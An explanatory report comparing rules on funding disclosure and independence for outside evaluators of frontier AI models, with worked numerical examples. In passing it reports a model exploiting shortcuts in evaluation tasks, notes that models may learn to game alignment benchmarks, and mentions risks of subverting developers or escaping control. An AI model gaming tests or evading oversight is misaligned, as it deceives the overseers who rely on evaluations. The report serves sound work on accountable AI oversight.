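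Readers would find disclosure especially hard to use here. If each company controlled the other's evaluator, each might use it to embarrass its rival, or the two might agree to go easy on each other. Readers would know about the conflict but not which way to correct for it, as with donors who own shares in developers, so banning control by a competitor seems better than requiring its disclosure.

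Goodfire's actual situation is less serious. If Anthropic still holds the stake in Goodfire that it bought in 2025, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake when assessing OpenAI.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with ties to companies advise on treatment guidelines but not vote. A tie counts if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. A similar rule for AI might let an assessor with money from Anthropic gather evidence on OpenAI's models, but leave the overall judgement of risk to people without such a tie.

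### What the open letter would forbid

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside developers. The AI Evaluator Forum responded on September 18 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions for such arrangements. According to Transluce, more than 200 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

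The first condition is that evaluators be "meaningfully independent", with full editorial control, and that they disclose and mitigate potential conflicts. It also sets three limits that disclosure cannot waive:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- The evaluator should not accept pay or any other reward that depends on what it finds.

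The ownership limit covers frontier AI companies in general, so it stops one developer from controlling another's evaluator. It probably would not affect Goodfire, because a minority shareholder does not own or govern a company in the usual sense.

Under the letter, a developer can pay an evaluator the full market rate as long as the amount does not depend on the findings, which is also Apollo Research's rule. The letter's bar on other significant business resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on consulting work by auditors, since both aim to stop a company from rewarding a friendly assessor through a side contract. But the Act lists the services that auditors may not sell, while the letter leaves "significant" undefined. FAR.AI, whose chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity, lets developers supply up to 10% of its revenue, and readers would disagree about whether that is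 significant.

The ban on contingent rewards covers a job that a developer promises in return for a good report. It would not cover the talks between Anthropic and METR's evaluator unless someone had made the job depend on the findings. Few people would put such a bargain in writing, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired can feel pressure without one.

Other conditions in the letter address pressure unrelated to fees. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue after they publish one. Such funding addresses the problem of repeat business better than disclosure does, but the letter does not identify who would provide it. Developers should also let evaluators reveal the "broader terms of the evaluation". Those terms could include the price, although the letter never mentions disclosing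 fees.

The letter also recommends that each developer embed several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. The benefit depends on the evaluators being independent of one another as well as of the developer, and none of the five conditions requires this. Some evaluators share people as well as donors. Bak-Coleman notes, for example, that a member of METR's board was a founding adviser to Transluce.

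### Access and the right to publish

An evaluator that takes no money may still want the developer to invite it back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this incentive because the standard covers the conditions of a single evaluation, and the incentive comes from the prospect of later ones.

Adan and colleagues define independence in a way that takes this into account. Under their definition, an independent evaluator can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep evaluating as new models come out, and test aggressively without risking its access. They consider a philanthropic grant to be under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they consider computing credits from a provider to be only partly under the evaluator's control. By that measure, the free tokens METR receives compromise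 its independence more than its donations do.

They applied the idea to twelve evaluation projects in Africa and to joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access the tests required never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and most of these projects had little to do with the disputes over Anthropic and OpenAI, but evaluators of unreleased models depend on the developer in a similar way.

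A developer can also shape what people learn by controlling what an evaluator publishes. In METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This disclosure covers the evidence rather than the money. Readers can see that they cannot check some of the conclusions, but they still have to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

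The open letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's redactions might still have been allowed under these terms. According to METR, Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which a lawyer could probably present as protecting intellectual property. The main change would have been that Anthropic eventually had to release the evidence.

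*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators who work inside a developer agree on a contract with it before the review begins. The contract would set the evaluator's access, the handling of sensitive information, safeguards for independence and conflicts of interest, and legal protection for the evaluator. Agreeing on access in advance would make it harder for a developer to restrict an evaluator who had started to find problems. According to the proposal, a developer with too much control over the evaluator's notes and records could also undermine the review's credibility. Readers would benefit most if the contract were public, because they could then see which restrictions the evaluator had accepted.

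### Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose to society. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. Signatories agree to bring in qualified, independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. They also agree to include any reports from these evaluators in the documents they send to the European Commission's AI Office, so the reports go first to a regulator rather than to the public.

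The European Commission's AI Office has been working out what "independent" should mean. In July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published an account of the discussion, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An evaluator should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

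Influence is a much lower threshold than the control that AEF-1 forbids. An evaluator that earns 30% of its income from a developer is probably not under that developer's control, but it would be hard to argue that the money has no influence. Read strictly, the EU's wording could rule out anyone the developer pays. A score avoids this by allowing degrees of independence, so an evaluator with one small contract could rank above an evaluator that depends on a single client.

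Scoring would also leave officials, rather than readers, to decide how much to discount an evaluation for a conflict of interest. Unlike ordinary readers, officials could ask to see the contract and the accounts. But they would need a sensible way to turn a share of revenue into a score, and no one has yet measured how developers' fees affect AI evaluations. Workshop participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops. So far it has described a way to score evaluators, but no duty to tell the public what a developer paid.

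### The United States

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Neither duty covers the income of a developer's evaluators.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. Unless the state chooses and pays the auditors, they will depend on developers for repeat business, which gives them the same incentive to please clients that rating agencies and financial auditors have. How well the independence requirement protects readers of the audits will depend on how the state applies it to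 fees, side contracts and former employees.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the nearest deadline. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that the companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of December. The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

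Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out these assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a demanding assessor with no other ties to the company or a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review.

Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments, and *Fortune* disclosed this at the top of the article. She wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start work and to face independent checks on their quality. She also favours accreditation where appropriate, which would suit a firm that already offers accredited assessments. Readers have good reason to be somewhat skeptical of that recommendation. They can rely more on her description of the accord, because anyone can check it against the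 published text.

The order of the deadlines may cause a further problem. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are due to hire their auditors in December but to set minimum standards for internal controls only in January. An auditor hired before those standards are set may have to negotiate with its own client over what to examine.

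An evaluation's narrow scope can mislead readers as much as an undisclosed fee can. In Desai's example, a developer hires a firm to test a few safeguards, the firm truthfully reports that they work, and customers take this as approval of the whole system. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is Canadian government guidance, recommends that evaluators explain which risks they are testing for and what kind of user the test represents, such as a typical customer or a malicious expert. Readers can then tell which questions the evaluation did not try to answer.

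Since 2001, American companies have had to publish what they pay their financial auditors. The headline provisions of the New York law, the Illinois law and the accord include no similar duty to publish an AI auditor's fee.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What it makes public or reports | Limits on ties to developers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 (December 2025) | Evaluator's potential conflicts, including competitors' shares and staff who currently work for the developer or a rival | Developer may not control the evaluator | Voluntary standard |
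| Forum's open letter (September 2026) | Conflicts, methods, access and terms of the evaluation | No ownership or governance by frontier AI companies, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on findings | Recommendation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Outside evaluators' reports, to the AI Office | Freedom from managerial, financial or operational influence, with scoring still in development | Law, with a voluntary code |
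| New York RAISE Act | Developers' safety frameworks and critical incidents | None among these duties | Law from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits of large developers from 2028 | Auditor must be independent | Law |
| White House Accord | Assessors' findings, overseen by a committee of the developer's board | Independence required but not defined | Nonbinding |

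## Would mandatory funding disclosure protect people who rely on AI evaluations?

The experiments on disclosure studied students, doctors, patients, investors and members of the public, but not AI evaluators or people who read AI evaluations, so any answer for AI is an inference from other fields. That inference mildly favours a disclosure rule. The general public would probably get little from it, but regulators, researchers and journalists could use the information, and some evaluators might avoid ties they would have to declare. A rule that covered only funding would miss other ways for developers to influence evaluators, such as control over what evaluators may publish.

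### How far AI evaluation resembles the cases studied

Disclosure helped most in experiments where advisers could refuse a conflict of interest, as some AI evaluators can. METR raised its $71 million without taking money from developers. Donors may be less willing to pay for the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028, since the law puts that duty on the companies. Refusing fees also makes hiring harder. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree, especially because AI companies pay so much.

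A disclosure rule also leads people to refuse a payment only when disclosing it would be embarrassing. A doctor might not want patients to know about a holiday from a drug company, but Apollo Research argues openly that evaluators should charge for their work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying for this and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A disclosure rule would not have deterred a payment that Anthropic was willing to announce. It is more likely to discourage ties that evaluators do not mention now, such as a researcher's side contract or shares.

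Professional norms give more reason for hope. In Sah's studies, disclosure typically made real financial and medical professionals less biased, perhaps because it reminded them of their duties. Many AI evaluators have norms of their own, as researchers who publish their methods and expect criticism. But the field has no licensing body, and working inside a developer may change an evaluator's idea of what is normal. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a desk, go to staff drinks and end up almost friends with the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Reminding evaluators to be honest would change little if they have sincerely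 come to see things the company's way.

Reputation kept some advisers honest in the laboratory, but those advisers had to impress the people they advised. Deck and Tracy's clients picked their own adviser, so good ratings brought in work. AI developers pick their own evaluators, and an evaluator known for finding faults may gain readers' trust but lose business. Developers have some reason to choose a credible evaluator, because approval from a firm that approves everything would not reassure readers. Bond issuers had the same reason to want credible ratings, yet S&P's ratings rose when it began to charge issuers.

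Outsiders can rerun some AI tests, such as attacking a released chatbot's safeguards, and publish the results, so an evaluator who badly overstated the safeguards' strength would risk exposure. However, evaluators make many choices that change the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million in simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by up to 59%. METR's initial analysis suggested that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours, but reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator can therefore defend a wide range of results in good faith, and Cain and Banker argue that disclosure is most likely to backfire when advisers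 have this much room to justify their advice.

Outsiders cannot rerun an assessment that relies on internal documents and unreleased models. They would also struggle to check a judgement about whether AI systems might escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra adds that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training only taught the model to game them. Readers also cannot check these assessments against outcomes, as they can check credit ratings against bond defaults.

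METR says it publishes evidence for the public, governments and companies. Those readers could do very different things with a funding disclosure.

| Reader | What they could do on learning who paid | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Ask for the contract or order a second test | Large investors, with long experience of analysts' advice, discounted it sensibly |
| Corporate buyers | Ask for another test or choose another product | Large investors if the buyer has its own experts, small investors if not |
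| Researchers and journalists | Compare the verdicts of paid and unpaid evaluators | Researchers used Indian fee data to find inflated credit ratings |
| The public | Trust the result less, if they hear about the payment | Patients who learned of their doctor's payments trusted the doctor as much as before |

Most people will hear about an evaluation from the developer or a news story, and may not be told who paid for it. But few readers meet an evaluator, so they should feel little of the pressure that led people to pick the worse lottery in Sah and colleagues' experiments.

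### When disclosure would help readers and when it would not

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to attack a chatbot's safeguards 1,000 times. The chatbot gives harmful help 100 times, so the true failure rate is 10%. The evaluator counts 40 of those cases as blocked because the help was vague or incomplete, and reports a rate of 6%. The evaluator may sincerely believe that vague help is harmless, but would have scored the answers more strictly without a client to please.

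Readers allow for some bias even if nobody tells them who paid. Suppose they add one percentage point to any reported rate when disclosure is optional. Suppose also that once disclosure is mandatory, they add three points if the evaluator declares a fee and none if the developer paid nothing.

| What happens | Reported failure rate | Readers add | Readers' estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
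| No disclosure | 6% | 1 point | 7% | 3 points too low |
| Disclosure, and the evaluator scores as before | 6% | 3 points | 9% | 1 point too low |
| Disclosure, and the evaluator counts 70 failures as blocked | 3% | 3 points | 6% | 4 points too low |
| Disclosure leads the evaluator to refuse the fee and score strictly | 10% | None | 10% | None |
| Disclosure of a fee that never affected the scoring | 10% | 3 points | 13% | 3 points too high |

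Disclosure makes readers add two more points to the reported rate than they did before, so it helps them as long as the evaluator responds by lowering that rate by less than two points. In the bottom row, the evaluator was honest all along. Readers would have estimated 11% without disclosure, so disclosure raises their error from one point to three.

These errors can change decisions. Suppose a hospital will buy a chatbot only if it thinks the safeguards fail at most 8% of the time. It should reject this one, but without disclosure it estimates 7% and buys it. If the evaluator discloses the fee and gives the same score, the hospital estimates 9% and rejects it. But suppose another chatbot really does fail 6% of the time, and a paid but honest evaluator reports exactly that. If the evaluator discloses the fee, the hospital again estimates 9% and rejects a product it should have bought.

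Real readers might well add less than three points. The French and Dutch doctors and the peer reviewers hardly changed their ratings when they saw funding disclosures. If evaluators' scoring also stayed the same, the result would be close to the top row, and the rule would have neither harmed nor much helped readers of that report.

Adding a fixed number of points is a crude correction. The evaluator in the example leaves out 40% of the failures. If it did the same with other safeguards, it would report 24% for a weak one that fails 40% of the time and 0.6% for a strong one that fails 1% of the time. Readers who added three points would estimate 27% for the weak safeguard, 13 points too low, and 3.6% for the strong one, more than three times the true rate. If the report gave the number of vague answers and explained how the evaluator scored them, readers could make the right correction even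 without knowing who paid.

### The case for a rule

The best argument for mandatory disclosure is that it would help people who study many evaluations at once. A single disclosed fee does not show that a verdict is wrong, but a hundred would let researchers compare paid and unpaid evaluators' verdicts on similar models. Baghai and Becker could make a similar comparison for Indian credit ratings only because the regulator had made agencies publish their fees. The researchers who mapped the funding behind system cards had only voluntary disclosures to work from.

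A mandatory rule would also spread the burden of being candid across all evaluators. In a September 2026 newsletter post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. The post relies on METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. An evaluator that had published nothing would have given critics less to quote. A mandatory rule would prevent evaluators from avoiding this kind of criticism by staying silent, and would let critics compare them all on the same information.

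Disclosure might also discourage ties that evaluators can easily do without. After the US required drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors, some doctors prescribed fewer branded drugs even before anyone could look up the payments. An evaluator's staff might similarly sell shares in a developer or turn down a paid talk if they had to report it. But drug companies kept paying consulting and speaking fees to the doctors they valued most, so a rule for AI evaluators might remove small personal conflicts and leave the main contract with the developer in place.

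Supporters can also argue that regulators need funding data before they can impose stronger rules. A limit like the SEC's 10% cap for rating agencies would be hard to enforce if nobody reported revenue, and the EU's AI Office would need similar figures to score how independent an evaluator is. However, this mainly supports reporting fees to a regulator, which could use the figures without publishing them. Governments also don't always wait for data. Congress restricted auditors' consulting work before researchers had agreed on whether that work made auditors lenient.

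### The case against a rule

The main worry is that disclosure could replace independence. Accounting firms once cited disclosure as a reason not to ban their consulting work, and AI developers could make the same argument. Anthropic has said that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over the next five years to build capacity for such evaluation. Direct payment could be well established and hard to replace by the time anyone designs a better system. The main alternatives are to ban developers' payments to evaluators, to pool fees from the whole industry, or to have a neutral body assign evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines the last two.

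Disclosure does not always block stronger rules. The US banned some conflicted payments to auditors and mortgage brokers after requiring or proposing disclosure, but rating agencies still take issuers' fees and disclose them. The auditors' ban followed the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, so whether AI evaluations get stronger rules might depend more on a major AI accident than on whether developers already disclosed their payments.

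A second problem is that readers don't know how much to correct for a developer's fee. This problem would shrink over time as researchers used the disclosures to estimate how much fees shift verdicts. Readers of the earliest disclosures would benefit least, and they may be the people deciding whether to rely on the first powerful models.

Disclosure could also hurt evaluators who do honest work for a fee. If readers lowered their trust in all paid evaluations equally, as the internists in Kesselheim's study did with company-funded trials, a developer might have no reason to choose a careful evaluator over a lenient one.

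Mandatory disclosure might lead some careful evaluators to stop taking developers' money. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, the main benefit of disclosure was that advisers avoided conflicts of interest, but everyone making an estimate still got an adviser. In AI evaluation, if a good evaluator turned down a developer's fee and no donor or government paid instead, a worse firm might do the test, or there might be no outside test at all. A disclosure rule would therefore be safer if evaluators also had other sources of funding.

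### Terms that a funding statement would not reveal

Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026), which cites two unnamed people who knew about the discussions. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

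The companies worry about trade secrets, especially when evaluators work inside their offices and could take what they learn to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, because the same few evaluators work with competing developers. But protecting trade secrets can also hide evidence about a model's risk. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can be relevant to judging that risk.

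Both companies disputed parts of the account, and *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises their replies. It reports that both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it can review and approve reports from new firms that are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually removes only confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

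Anthropic's reply is compatible with Reuters' sources if they were describing talks with newer evaluators. In that case, the firms that readers know least about would have the least freedom. Two days after the story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It said it cannot make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

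Barring an evaluator from working for two companies at once could also make it more dependent on one of them. An evaluator that earned a fifth of its income from each of five developers could afford to lose one. If it could work for only one at a time, it would have more to lose from an unfavourable report.

Someone who knew only that OpenAI had paid Apollo Research would not know the terms of their November agreement, and such details can matter. As quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.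 These terms are fairly good for readers, who would at least learn that something was missing.

An evaluator that takes no fee may still make concessions to developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had a right to approve the report. However, METR let each company withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says that its need for strong working relationships with the companies influenced such choices, but that it stands by its conclusions. A funding statement would correctly show that METR took no money from the companies, but readers might wrongly conclude that the companies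 had no influence.

A disclosure rule for published reports would also miss the tests that developers never publish. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a developer hires three honest evaluators to test a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. Because each evaluator tries different attacks, they measure failure rates of 7%, 10% and 13%. The developer publishes only the report with the 7% result. Its evaluator correctly declares the fee and is unbiased, yet anyone who takes the report at face value will estimate a rate three points too low. This error is as large as the one readers made without disclosure in the earlier example, where the evaluator was biased.

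Sometimes no evaluation takes place, and rules about paid evaluations would not make a developer agree to one. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### What a useful rule would require

A useful rule would at least require disclosure of the amount of the payment, as India's did for rating agencies, and the share of the evaluator's revenue that comes from the developer. Both are necessary because evaluators differ so much in size. A $500,000 fee would be a quarter of the revenue of a nonprofit that takes in $2 million a year, but a negligible share of a global consulting firm's. The consulting firm might still want to please the developer because of other business between them, so the rule should cover all payments in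 either direction, not just the evaluation fee. It should also require evaluators to value free tokens at the price other customers pay.

Developers should repeat the funding disclosure wherever they quote an evaluation's results, because most readers will see the verdict in a system card or a news story and would miss a disclosure in the evaluator's annual accounts. Peer reviewers who saw a disclosure next to the manuscript still mostly ignored it, so better placement would mainly help readers who already want the information.

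The evidence for look-back periods is weaker, because none of the experiments compared a rule that covers recent ties with one that covers only current ones. The argument for them rests on medical and scientific practice and on the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. A rule could cover the past four years, as *PNAS* does, along with any current talks about a future job. Friendships are harder to list, and naming friends would invade people's privacy. METR's general statement that some staff have strong social ties to AI companies may be about as much as a rule could reasonably require.

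The rule should also cover publication terms. Readers need to know whether the developer could veto the report, what it could remove and on what grounds, whether the evaluator agreed with the cuts, and whether the developer could withdraw from the evaluation without anyone finding out. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to the unredacted text and judged the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. Other evaluators could use the same format. OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports describe the tested system, the budget and the checks for misleading results, but its list omits who paid and what the evaluator was free to publish.

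Edwards told Krywko that redactions "are going to be a political and commercial question, not a technical one". If so, it matters who decides what to redact. Disclosure lets readers see that a developer removed something, but the developer still decides what to remove. A regulator with access to the full report could at least check whether the developer's stated reason for a redaction was true.

A list of all commissioned tests would show readers which reports developers haven't published. Each entry could give the developer, the evaluator, the subject, the dates, and whether the report is public. In the example with three evaluators, readers would know that two other reports existed and could ask for them. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason.

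Secrecy is the main obstacle to such a list. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy under which only the researchers directly involved know which developer has given METR access to a non-public model, and they refer to it only by a codename. Publishing an entry at the start of a test could reveal that an unreleased model exists. Evaluators could instead file entries privately with a regulator, which would publish them when the developer released the model or, because some models are never released, after a fixed period.

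Developers and evaluators could also make it harder to hide bad results by agreeing in advance on what to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI covers four such claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. Readers can now check whether Apollo's reports reach a conclusion on each claim, and ask why if any conclusion is missing.

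Disclosures would do more good if experts used them on behalf of other readers. Expertise alone was not enough for the doctors and peer reviewers, who lacked the feedback that large investors got from share prices. An official who receives AI evaluations would need a similar check, such as the right to see the underlying answers and rescore some of them.

In the example with 1,000 attacks, the evaluator counted 40 vague but harmful answers as blocked. An official who rescored a random 200 of the 1,000 answers would expect to find about eight of them, which would suggest that the evaluator had understated the failure rate by about four percentage points. A funding statement cannot provide that figure. The official could then publish the correction for all readers of the original report, including those who would never have looked up who paid for it. Rescoring would also show whether other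 evaluators, paid or unpaid, had scored strictly.
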